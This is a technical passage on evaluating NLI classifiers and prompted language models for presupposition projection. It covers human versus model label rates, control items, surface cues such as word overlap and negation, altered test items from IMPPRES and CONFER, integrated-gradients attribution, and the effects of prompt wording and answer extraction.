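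For "again", the human figure of 75.8 percent counts individual judgments, while DeBERTa's 95 percent counts one label per pair. If 75.8 percent of readers chose entailment for every pair with "again", a model that always gave the majority label would choose entailment 100 percent of the time. DeBERTa could therefore agree with most readers on nearly every pair, so its higher figure doesn't show that it projects too much. The figures can differ because a single label can't represent the quarter of judgments that weren't entailment.

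This excuse doesn't fully cover manner adverbs. Suppose that readers were unanimous on every pair where most chose entailment, and evenly split on all the others. Those assumptions require the fewest possible pairs with an entailment majority, and 16.6 percent of pairs would still need one to produce the overall rate:

0.166 × 100 + 0.834 × 50 = 58.3

DeBERTa chose entailment for only 8.5 percent of the pairs. If both figures cover the same pairs, the model went against the majority on at least 8 percent of them, and on far more if the pairs resembled one another. A tester can avoid having to infer this disagreement by reporting the model's probabilities for each label, or by comparing its labels with the majority labels pair by pair.

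### When readers fail the controls

Asami and Sugawara could not interpret the models' answers to the target pairs in questions and modal sentences, because the models did poorly on the controls for those environments. The IMPPRES filter discards such pairs for the same reason.

However, human readers also did poorly on those controls. This undermines the usual reason for excluding a model that fails them, that no competent reader could get them wrong. Excluding the model is still right if the aim is to measure projection, but a failed control doesn't show that the model differs from human readers, who may have made the same mistake. The human rates for questions and modals need the same caution as the model's, since some people who accepted the presupposition may also have read the question as a statement.

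The readers' trouble could have several causes. With "Maybe Theo stopped smoking", someone who follows the loose standard of NLI may decide that Theo probably did stop, since the speaker must have had a reason to mention it. With the question, one reader may think that something must have prompted it, while another may choose contradiction because the speaker isn't claiming that Theo stopped. Both may understand the sentence but not know what the three labels mean when the premise makes no claim.

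### Whether a question can be a premise

Under a strict definition of entailment, a question can't be a premise. The prompt in *There is No Spoon* (Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, 2026) tells models to answer "entailment" if "whenever the premise is true, the hypothesis is also true". A question such as "Did the unicorns hit the ball?" is never true. Taken literally, every hypothesis then meets the condition, because there is no case in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. Every hypothesis also meets the prompt's condition for contradiction, for the same reason, so both labels apply.

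The older definition of Dagan and colleagues avoids the problem because it is based on what a person reading the text would infer. People often infer things from questions. Someone who hears "Has Theo stopped smoking?" can infer that Theo used to smoke, even though nobody has asserted it. So the task makes sense for questions if the instructions are about what a reader would conclude rather than what must be true whenever the premise is true.

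An even better option is to ask about the speaker, as Sieker and Solstad did. "Is the speaker certain that Theo used to smoke?" means the same thing whether the speaker has stated, denied or supposed that Theo stopped, or asked whether he did. This format also provides a control, because "Is the speaker certain that Theo stopped smoking?" should get a clear no after a question, an if-clause or "maybe". Sieker and Solstad used 30 items of broadly this kind to check that people were paying attention.

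A tester can adapt the method to an NLI classifier by putting the speaker into the text:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| "Nora asked, 'Did Theo stop smoking?'" | "Nora believes that Theo used to smoke" | entailment |
| "Nora asked, 'Did Theo stop smoking?'" | "Nora is certain that Theo stopped smoking" | contradiction |

The premise is now a statement about Nora that can be true or false. A drawback, shared by any question about a speaker's certainty, is that the hypothesis concerns her beliefs rather than Theo's past. The wording also differs more from the pairs used to train classifiers, so the tester should use it for all five forms, not only for questions.

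### Later models on the same controls

Wörgötter and colleagues ran similar controls on more recent models. Their target sentences presuppose that something exists. For example, "All unicorns hit the ball" presupposes that unicorns exist. They compared a DeBERTa classifier trained on five NLI datasets with two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, prompted without examples. Each cell gives the model's percentage accuracy on the controls, followed by the percentage of cases in which it accepted that the things mentioned existed.

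| Form | DeBERTa | Llama, prompted | Gemma, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 / 86.6 | 100 / 88.6 | 100 / 91.7 |
| Question | 100 / 72.2 | 4.5 / 58.8 | 0 / 94.6 |
| If-clause | 69.8 / 87.1 | 1.3 / 81.4 | 32.5 / 87.9 |
| Modal | 100 / 74.8 | 6.0 / 85.5 | 8.5 / 87.8 |

Gemma got every question control wrong, so its apparent projection rate of 94.6 percent on questions, its highest, is not evidence of projection.

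Wörgötter and colleagues attribute the failures to a tendency to label any negated hypothesis a contradiction. This tendency can explain only about half of the failures, because half of the control hypotheses were affirmative and a model with no other fault would still have scored about 50 percent. The models scored near zero, so they must also have mislabelled nearly all the affirmative hypotheses, most likely by treating "The unicorns hit the ball" as entailed by a question asking whether they did.

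Training on NLI data helped a great deal. Versions of Llama and Gemma trained on three NLI datasets got at least 95 percent of the if-clause and modal controls right, but only 62.4 and 67.1 percent of the question controls. One of the three datasets was WANLI, whose annotators had been told that a question entails its presuppositions. These models and DeBERTa, which was also trained on WANLI, may have learned part of their treatment of questions from that rule.

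Of the three models in the table, only DeBERTa has figures for questions and modals that can be taken at face value. It inferred existence less often from these sentences than from plain ones, as Wörgötter and colleagues expected from linguistic theory. They collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether the drop is the right size. The averages also include sentences with "some" and "no", which don't normally presuppose that anything exists. The study left out negation because "All unicorns did not hit the ball" can mean either that none did or that only some did.

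## Checking whether a correct answer depends on the trigger

A model can correctly infer "Theo used to smoke" from "Theo didn't stop smoking", and from its question, if-clause and modal versions, without relying on the trigger "stop". A tester can check for this by replacing the trigger with a word that removes the presupposition and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model also infers "Theo used to smoke" from "Theo didn't discuss smoking", its first answer probably came from a surface cue, a feature of the wording that often occurs with one label.

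### Surface cues that produce correct labels

Three cues matter most for presupposition: word overlap, "not" in the hypothesis, and the position of the trigger. A model that relies on overlap may accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words, any unbroken run of words from the premise, or any complete clause in it. In the table, each cue gives the right label for the first item and the wrong label for the second.

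| Cue | Right by accident | Exposes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| All the words overlap, so entailment | "Theo didn't know that Nora had called Marek" / "Nora had called Marek" (entailment) | Same premise / "Marek had called Nora" (neutral) |
| An unbroken run of words, so entailment | The same item | "Theo didn't know that the man with Marek had left" / "Marek had left" (neutral) |
| A complete clause, so entailment | The same item | "Theo didn't say that Nora had called Marek" / "Nora had called Marek" (neutral) |
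| "Not" in the hypothesis, so contradiction | "The cat escaped" / "The cat didn't use to be captive" (contradiction) | "Marek didn't begin taking piano lessons" / "Just before then, Marek was not taking piano lessons" (entailment) |
| A possessive in the main clause, so entailment | "If Theo takes the train, his wife will meet him" / "Theo has a wife" (entailment) | "If Theo takes the train, his boss will meet him" / "Theo has a wife" (neutral) |

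McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, identified the three versions of the overlap cue and built HANS, a test set in which they often give the wrong label. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the cue gave the correct label. When it gave the wrong one, they were usually right less than 10 percent of the time, although guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. In one HANS pair, "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" and "The judges shouted", the first sentence presupposes the second, and the cue gives the correct label.

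The training data encourage reliance on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support this cue and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these pairs correctly by learning to predict contradiction whenever it sees this pattern, but that rule fails on "Theo didn't stop smoking" and "Theo used to smoke".

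Newer models may use overlap too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model, did best on the datasets whose premises and hypotheses shared the most wording, though those datasets may also have been easier in other ways. A tester can measure how well overlap alone predicts the labels. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, includes a baseline that guesses labels only from overlap. The baseline's F1 score was 57 percent on the unfiltered pairs and 40 percent on a harder selection.

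The evidence for the "not" cue comes from classifiers given only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained one that correctly labelled 67 percent of the pairs in SNLI, an older dataset based on photo captions, and about 53 percent of those in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35 percent. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction, probably because negating the premise is a quick way to write a false hypothesis. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that all 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses containing "nobody is" are labelled contradiction. IMPPRES doesn't control for this cue, because a third of its target pairs have a negated presupposition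 as the hypothesis, and the right label for these is always contradiction.

The mere presence of a trigger can also act as a cue. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) embedded ordinary premises under triggers such as "know" and "realize", which should not have changed the correct labels. OpenAI's models of the time then answered "entailment" more often, whether or not it was correct.

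### How Kabbara and Cheung altered IMPPRES

Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested them on IMPPRES items altered in four ways:

- **Possession removed.** "Alice's painting is amazing" became "Alice is amazing". The hypothesis was still "Alice has a painting", so the label changed to neutral.
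- **Names replaced.** The premise received new names and the hypothesis kept the old ones, which also made the label neutral.
- **First half only.** The model saw only half the premise, and the label stayed the same.
- **Words shuffled.** Both sentences lost their word order, and the label stayed the same.

Removing the possession reduced BERT's accuracy from 70.6 to 62.4 percent and RoBERTa's from 64.8 to 35.2 percent. The table shows BERT's accuracy after the other three changes, for four of the nine trigger types.

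| Trigger | Original | Names replaced | First half only | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | 70.6 | 26.3 | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| Cleft, existence | 63.0 | 15.8 | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| Embedded question | 66.4 | 28.6 | 50.2 | 52.3 |
| Change-of-state verb | 30.4 | 36.8 | 37.3 | 27.8 |

Across both models and all nine types, accuracy rose in 13 of 18 comparisons when the model saw only half the premise. A model that used the whole premise should usually have done worse. BERT's score on change-of-state verbs was already below chance, so changes to it mean little.

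Kabbara and Cheung also examined 100 random items of each type. When a change-of-state pair had the same verb in both sentences, as in "Rene might have hidden" and "Rene hid", BERT answered "entailment" 85 percent of the time and was wrong each time. For clefts, it correctly labelled every hypothesis containing "no one" a contradiction, but got only 53 percent of the others right. They concluded that the models relied on lexical and structural cues that don't carry over to altered items, rather than pragmatic reasoning.

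That conclusion is too strong for BERT and possessives. BERT labelled 707 of the 1,900 possessive pairs as entailment before the change and kept that label for only 4 of them afterwards, so its entailment answers did depend on the possession. It kept its contradiction label far more often, for 529 of 941 pairs. Many of those pairs have hypotheses such as "Alice doesn't have a painting", so the "not" cue is a likely cause.

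The overall accuracies don't show this because they don't track individual items. A better measure is consistency, the share of items for which the model gets both the original and the altered version right. In the study by Román Jaimes, a small classifier with 89.4 percent accuracy on ordinary pairs had a consistency of only 63.5 percent on a set of altered ones. The published counts put BERT's consistency between 69 and 99 percent on the 500 possessive pairs whose original label was entailment. BERT got 496 of these right at first. Of the 707 pairs it had labelled entailment, 152 failed to change to neutral. If all 152 were among the 496, BERT got 344 right both times, and if none were, it got all 496 right both times.

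The name test has a different weakness, since replacing a name doesn't always remove the inference. "It is Becky who danced" implies that someone danced, and so does "It is Linda who danced." Automatic relabelling would still mark that pair as neutral, which may explain part of the especially large drop for clefts. Kabbara and Cheung describe checking 100 items by hand for the possession rule, but not for the name rule.

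### The proviso problem

More recent tests of this kind use if-sentences with the trigger in the main clause, where readers infer more than standard theories predict. In *Independence Day?*, Mandelkern and Rothschild (2018) discuss the example "If Theo hates sonnets, then so does his wife". According to standard theories, it presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But someone who knows nothing about Theo will normally conclude that he has a wife, whatever he thinks of sonnets. The linguist Bart Geurts named this mismatch the proviso problem in 1996.

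Sometimes the weaker, conditional prediction is right. "If Buganda is a monarchy, then Buganda's king will be at the meeting" suggests only that Buganda has a king if it is a monarchy. One proposed explanation for why readers instead infer outright that Theo has a wife is that they treat his marriage and his taste in poetry as independent. The probability that he has a wife is then the same whether or not he hates sonnets, so accepting that he has a wife if he hates sonnets means accepting that he has a wife.

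Mandelkern and Rothschild object that accepting the conditional claim can itself make the two facts dependent. Suppose the two facts are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Accepting the conditional rules out the case in which Theo hates sonnets and has no wife. He now has a wife in two of the three remaining cases (a probability of about 0.67), and is certain to have one if he hates sonnets. The two facts are no longer independent, yet the reader still has no reason to be sure that he is married. Linguists have not agreed on a solution, so it is hard to use theory to set the correct label.

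### CONFER

Azin and colleagues built CONFER to test if-sentences of this kind. Two linguists wrote templates, and GPT-3.5 filled them to produce 3,600 sentences with either a possessive or "again" as the trigger. Further versions, including negated ones and questions, brought the dataset to 18,000 pairs. The sentences fall into five types according to how the if-clause relates to the presupposition. In "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party", the if-clause supplies the presupposition. The sentence therefore leaves open whether he has a daughter, and the label is neutral. In "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport", the if-clause is unrelated to whether John has a sister, and the label is entailment.

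Before any training on CONFER, RoBERTa correctly labeled 85 percent of the possessive items with an unrelated if-clause and all of those with "again". On the three types where the if-clause logically bears on the presupposition, it was right only 43 to 49 percent of the time. DeBERTa's results were similar. One would expect this pattern from models that accept a presupposition too readily when something else in the sentence should block it.

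Prompted models tended to make the opposite mistake. Without worked examples, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got only 12 percent of the possessive items and 3 percent of the "again" items right on the unrelated type. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was 64 percent accurate overall. But the models were told to answer "entailment" only if the hypothesis "must always be true", and "neutral" is a reasonable answer under that strict standard.

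### Replacing the trigger phrase

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CONFER, tests more directly whether the answer depends on the trigger. It alters 900 CONFER pairs to make a dataset of about 8,500. All 900 originals are labelled entailment. Each pair also has a second label, based on theory, which is always neutral.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained for NLI only on MultiNLI, scored 100 percent on the originals against the first set of labels and 0 percent against the second. The researchers concluded that the models' answers match people's judgments rather than theory. But a program that answers "entailment" to everything would get the same two scores, so the 100 percent score doesn't show that the models detected the trigger or even used the premise.

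The altered items are more informative. In one group, the researchers replaced the trigger phrase so that the hypothesis no longer followed. One set of premises is about what Nadia will never do again if she goes to a conference, and the hypothesis is always that she has watched *Star Wars*:

| What Nadia will never do again | Version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Watch *Star Wars* | original | entailment |
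| Watch a George Lucas movie | altered | neutral |
| Watch *Titanic* | altered | neutral |

The models gave the correct neutral label to only 24 to 52 percent of the altered items. Always answering "entailment" would have scored zero, so the change did affect some of their answers, but a model that identified what Nadia must have watched would have scored far higher. The researchers suggest that the models relied on the trigger's position in the sentence, since "again" at the end of the main clause usually appeared with the label "entailment", regardless of what came before it.

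Training on CONFER introduced new errors. After one pass through its training data, all four models, including small versions of Llama and Gemma, scored below 4 percent on the altered "again" items. DeBERTa also failed every altered possessive item with an unrelated if-clause, although Llama got more than 80 percent of them right.

The trained models made the opposite error when the researchers changed the if-clause but kept the trigger. "If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again" still implies that she has watched it. On altered "again" items like this one, Llama was right 47 percent of the time and the other three less than 15 percent. The wrong answers were mostly "neutral". Before the training, every model except Gemma had scored above 80 percent on the same items.

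The researchers trace this error to CONFER pairs such as one saying that if Tammy listens to a particular pop song, she will never listen to pop songs again. In that pair, the if-clause concerns the same activity as the trigger, and the label is neutral. The models may have learned to answer "neutral" whenever "again" appears with a related if-clause. The same shortcut would explain the errors with *Titanic*. An if-clause about a conference is unrelated to films, so a model that uses the shortcut answers "entailment" even when the film is wrong. If the models do use this shortcut, the presupposition data trained them to rely on the if-clause instead of the trigger phrase.

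### Integrated gradients

The same study also used attribution, which assigns each word a share of the credit for a model's answer. Its method, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The formula is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's score for a label, x is the input as a list of numbers, and x′ is a baseline that stands for the absence of input, such as all zeros. The calculation has four steps:

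1. Start at the baseline and move towards the real input in a straight line, as α goes from 0 to 1.
2. At each point, calculate the gradient, which is how fast F changes when the number xᵢ changes slightly.
3. Average the gradients along the line.
4. Multiply the average by the distance between xᵢ and its baseline value.

Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so without the path, x would get no credit. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

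Azin and colleagues calculated the ratio of the trigger words' attribution to the average attribution of all the words. They did this for models trained on CONFER and for sentences with more complex structure, such as "Either Sarah doesn't attend conference, or she and her friend do". RoBERTa and DeBERTa were both about 99 percent accurate or better, but RoBERTa's ratio was between 11 and 17, while DeBERTa's was below 1. Models with similar accuracy can therefore put very different weight on the trigger.

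However, the ratio may exaggerate the difference. Attributions can be negative, and the study reports some negative ratios for Llama and Gemma. If positive and negative values nearly cancel out, the average becomes tiny and the ratio becomes large. Suppose two models each give the trigger word in a ten-word input an attribution of 0.09. If the other nine words add up to −0.01 in the first model, the average is 0.008 and the ratio is about 11. If they add up to 0.86 in the second, the average is 0.095 and the ratio is just under 1, even though the trigger contributed the same amount. Publishing the raw attributions along with the ratios would solve this problem.

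### What attribution can and cannot show

Attribution is useful for choosing what to test next. DeBERTa's low ratio suggested that its answers might not depend on the trigger phrase, and its failures on the replaced phrases supported this. But RoBERTa, which had a high ratio, also failed on nearly all the altered "again" items, and its attribution to the trigger hardly differed between the original and altered sentences. RoBERTa may have given weight to "again" and little to the film's title, or it may have given weight to the whole phrase without comparing it with the hypothesis, and a high ratio is compatible with either explanation.

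*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods that includes integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a flexible model responds to changes near a given input. Two models can have identical attributions but respond quite differently, and a model may still depend on a word whose attribution is zero. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that the attributions for RoBERTa and DeBERTa are misleading, but it does mean that they need a separate check. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simplest one, changing the input many times and recording the output.

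The choice of baseline is another source of uncertainty because it can affect the result. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists several candidates, including zeros, a mask symbol, padding and the average word.

The result of the check can also depend on how the tester changes the input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 percent of words with the highest importance scores and tested whether they preserved the model's answer better than randomly chosen words did. They used scores based on attention and on simple gradients rather than integrated gradients. On an NLI dataset, the words chosen by a Llama 3.2 model's attention scores beat random words 86.4 percent of the time when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 42.6 percent of the time when they replaced them with words from other examples.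 Deletion leaves broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the broken text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution as faithful only if the scores predict what happens when the input changes, and only for changes of the kind that appeared in the model's training data. Replacing "Star Wars" with "Titanic" comes much closer to meeting that second condition than deleting the words does.

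Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between how well the scores passed their test and how closely they matched the words people marked as important. So if "his wife" is the darkest phrase in a picture of the scores, that match with human intuition isn't a reason to trust the picture as evidence of human reasoning.

### Labels from a single annotator

A single computational linguist reviewed the altered items in the 2026 study, so its "human" labels are not a sample of readers' judgments, and nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. For CONFER, a second annotator labelled 20 percent of the pairs and agreed with the first 99.86 percent of the time. Agreement that high is unusual for presupposition and probably means that the label followed from the sentence type. It shows that the two annotators applied the scheme consistently, but not that ordinary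 readers would choose the same labels.

The sentence "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" appears in both papers with different interpretations. According to the CONFER paper, it naturally presupposes only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. That makes "John has a wetsuit" neutral, but the 2026 dataset labels it an entailment. Azin and colleagues later collected ratings from people, who treated the inference as a matter of degree.

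Some altered items are doubtful too. After "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his garment", the label for "Matt has a wetsuit" is neutral, but a reader could reasonably guess that the garment is a wetsuit. Other items change too much at once, as when "John's friend will bring her wetsuit" replaces "he'll bring his wetsuit". The *Titanic* items are much clearer, and the very low scores on "again" after training are unlikely to be due to faulty labels. The range of 24 to 52 percent is less certain because it includes both clear and doubtful items.

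### A small set for one negated verb

These studies altered mostly possessives and "again". The same method works for a negated aspectual verb, with six pairs about Theo:

| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Theo didn't stop smoking" | "Just before then, Theo was a smoker" | entailment |
| 2 | "Theo didn't start smoking" | "Just before then, Theo was a smoker" | contradiction |
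| 3 | "Theo didn't start smoking" | "Just before then, Theo was not a smoker" | entailment |
| 4 | "Theo didn't discuss smoking" | "Just before then, Theo was a smoker" | neutral |
| 5 | "Theo didn't stop drinking" | "Just before then, Theo was a smoker" | neutral |
| 6 | "Theo didn't stop smoking" | "Theo stopped smoking" | contradiction |

Pair 1 is the original item. Pair 2 reverses the presupposition by changing one word, and pair 3 does so by putting "not" in the hypothesis. Pair 4 removes the trigger, and pair 5 keeps it but changes the activity, as in the swap of *Star Wars* for *Titanic*. Pair 6 is a control for negation, like the one in the IMPPRES filter.

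The next table shows how to read the most likely patterns, with E for entailment, C for contradiction and N for neutral.

| Answers to pairs 1–6 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| E C E N N C | The answer depends on the verb, the activity and the negation |
| E C E N N E | The model ignores "didn't" |
| E C E N E C | The model uses the verb but doesn't check the activity |
| E E C E N C | The model links "smoking" with "smoker" whatever the verb, and treats "not" in the hypothesis as contradiction |
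| E E E E E E | The model gives a constant answer |
| C C N C C C | The model treats a negation found only in the premise as contradiction |
| N N N N N C | The model allows for cancellation, or doesn't know what the verbs presuppose |

The tester can separate the two explanations in the last row by using the plain premises "Theo stopped smoking" and "Theo started smoking". A model that gets those right has learned what the verbs presuppose and may be allowing for cancellation. A model could also produce the first pattern by treating "didn't stop" as "continued" and "didn't start" as "remained a non-smoker". The tester can rule this out by turning the premises of pairs 1 to 5 into questions.

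The tester should repeat the set with other names, activities and aspectual verbs, and count a set as correct only if all six answers are right. Random guessing would pass one set in 729. A model that gets each pair right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 26 percent of sets. Human readers also need to label all six pairs. Some may choose neutral for pair 2, for example, because a sentence saying that Theo didn't start smoking could also describe someone who already smoked.

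## Testing prompted language models

A language model's answer to an item can change with the prompt. If the model labels "Theo used to smoke" as neutral given "Theo didn't stop smoking", it may have missed the presupposition, or it may have followed an instruction to accept only what is certain.

### "Must it be true?" and "How likely is it?"

Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to Theo having smoked in the past, with the remainder covering the possibility that the speaker means he never smoked. The table shows sensible answers from this model to four questions adapted from published prompts.

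| Question after "Theo didn't stop smoking" | Sensible answer | Looks like projection? |
|---|---|---|
| Is "Theo used to smoke" true whenever the premise is true? | neutral | no |
| Is "Theo used to smoke" true, false or unclear, given the text and what you know of the world? | "true" or "unclear" | depends on the model's cut-off |
| How likely is it that Theo used to smoke, from 0 to 7? | 6 | yes |
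| How certain is the speaker that Theo used to smoke, from −3 to 3? | 2 | yes |

The model's answers are consistent, because something can be 90 percent likely without having to be true. The first question is also the hardest to score. Under the semantic definition of presupposition, "Theo didn't stop smoking" can't be true unless he used to smoke, so "entailment" is a correct answer too.

The first wording comes from Wörgötter and colleagues, the second and fourth from Atwell and colleagues, and the third from the May 2026 study of if-sentences by Azin and colleagues. A low rate in one study and a high rating in another may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than the models.

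Smaller changes in wording also matter. In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the questions that Degen and Tonhauser had used with people. In one, Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", and the model rates from 0 to 1 whether Paul is certain that Julian does. When the researchers asked what Paul believes instead of what he is certain of, GPT-4's ratings no longer captured the differences between verbs, but their relation to prior beliefs became more like that of human ratings.

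Pan and Bergen also found that a small mathematical model of a listener reasoning about a speaker's beliefs predicted human ratings of "know" and "think" better than the GPT models did. But researchers had fitted that model's three free parameters to human ratings of similar sentences, an advantage the GPT models didn't have.

The tester should give the model the same question the raters answered, then repeat the test with a few paraphrases and report the range of scores. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test of irony, indirect requests and other implied meanings, used three wordings for each type of prompt.

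### Label order and worked examples

A model that tends to pick the first option when unsure will seem to project presuppositions if the prompt lists "true" first, as Atwell and colleagues' prompt for NOPE does. Their prompt for MegaVeridicality lists "no" first, so there the same habit would look like a failure to project. The tester can check for this by running all six orders of the three labels. If the model chooses "true" in every order, label order isn't the reason, but if it does so only in the two orders that begin with "true", its answer isn't evidence that it drew the inference.

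Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they can also teach it a shortcut. Atwell and colleagues' prompt for NOPE has three examples, one for each label. The only one with a negated trigger, "Max didn't manage to sit up", has the answer "unclear". This could lead a model to label presuppositions under negation "unclear" in general. Adding a negated example with the answer "true" would remove that hint.

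The choice of examples in a prompt can affect results more than whether the prompt has any. Wörgötter and colleagues tried five random sets of six ordinary NLI pairs as examples with Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Gemma 3 12B (2025). Gemma's accuracy on the if-clause controls averaged 33 percent, the same as without examples, but the standard deviation across the five sets was 14.5 points. How often the models inferred that the things mentioned existed also varied, with standard deviations of up to 15 points for Llama and 20 for Gemma. A result from a single set could easily be due to the particular examples chosen.

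### Reading the answer

The simplest method is to read the label from the model's text, but this fails if the model doesn't follow the required format. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, asked models whether conclusions followed logically from a set of statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) scored 5 percent because the researchers' program could interpret only about 5 percent of its answers. GPT-5 (2025) scored 100 percent. A tester should report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Length limits can cause the same problem. Atwell and colleagues allowed only five tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that began with "Based on the text above" would have reached the limit before giving its answer.

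With many open-weight models, the tester can instead read the probability of each label directly. If s(k) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label k as its next word, the label's share is:

share(k) = exp(s(k)) ÷ Σ exp(s(j)), summed over the three labels j

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to "entailment", 0.20 to "neutral" and 0.01 to "contradiction", and the remaining 0.69 to other words, such as "The". The generated text may then begin with "The", but dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.31, gives the labels shares of 32, 65 and 3 percent. The probability of a label made of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

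These shares are hard to interpret alone, because a model may favour a common word such as "neutral" whatever the item. Comparing two items is more informative. If the share for entailment is 32 percent after "Theo didn't stop smoking" and 5 percent after "Theo didn't discuss smoking", the trigger affects the model even though "neutral" has the largest share both times.

The probabilities a language model assigns can show abilities that don't appear in its written answers. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do, and found near-perfect accuracy in the probabilities of Llama-2-70B (2023). Sieker and Zarrieß found a related difference using German sentences where one word carries a presupposition and its alternative doesn't, such as "the" and "a". GPT-5 always chose the right word to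 fill in a blank, but when asked whether a completed sentence was appropriate, it was right only 86 percent of the time. A wrong written judgment is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use the presupposition trigger correctly.

If the probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. The temperature, which controls randomness, must be above zero. At zero the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so a 51 percent preference looks the same as a 99 percent one. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of that answer's share in n trials is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). When p is 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points with 20 trials and 5 with 100.

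### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could help a model work out that people can only stop doing something they have done. It could also lead the model to think of a lifelong non-smoker as a counterexample and switch its answer to "neutral". Cao and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step slightly raised the proportion of errors that came from taking a remark too literally, while instructions to consider the speaker's state of mind lowered it. They didn't test presupposition, where the effects could differ.

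Asking models to reason can also make a comparison with people unfair. Azin and colleagues told their models to think step by step and consider three questions, including how the if-clause affects the likelihood of the target statement. The human raters read otherwise similar instructions without these prompts. A fair test would run the models with and without reasoning.

Models sometimes write out their reasoning even when thinking is turned off. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), human annotators found visible reasoning in 4 percent of yes-or-no answers, 30 percent of multiple-choice answers and every open-ended answer that models gave with thinking off. Under a stricter setting, the figures were 0, 12 and 57 percent. A tester who wants immediate judgments should therefore use a closed format and check the output for reasoning.

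### Items the model may have seen

A model may have seen the passages and labels of MegaVeridicality and the CommitmentBank during training, as well as those of NOPE. The first two are older than NOPE, and the CommitmentBank is part of SuperGLUE, a widely copied collection of language tests.

Wörgötter and colleagues wrote their own sentences, such as "All unicorns hit the ball", partly to avoid this problem, but these sentences are no longer new once they are published. A tester who needs an existing dataset can write a new version of each item, with the same verb and structure but different people and events, and collect readers' ratings for both versions. If the model agrees with readers much better on the published version, memorisation is a likely reason. If it agrees equally well on both, memorised labels can't explain much of its score.

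### Agreement with human ratings on three datasets

Atwell and colleagues also tested their six open-weight models, from 2023 and 2024, on the CommitmentBank and MegaVeridicality. For these two datasets, they calculated rank correlations with human ratings instead of the macro F1 they used for NOPE. The CommitmentBank figures here are for prompts that included the context sentences.

| Model | CommitmentBank, no examples | CommitmentBank, examples | MegaVeridicality, no examples | MegaVeridicality, examples |
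|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mistral | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Phi 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The CommitmentBank results are better evidence about projection than the MegaVeridicality results, because all of the triggers in CommitmentBank are embedded. MegaVeridicality mixes plain and negated sentences, so a model gets some credit just for treating "knew" and "didn't know" differently.

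Adding examples to the prompt greatly improved results on MegaVeridicality, where models were told to answer "yes" only if sure. Atwell and colleagues suggest that models may avoid answering "yes" without examples because sentences like "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" contain so little detail. On NOPE, however, examples lowered Llama 3.1's macro F1 from 0.49 to 0.43.

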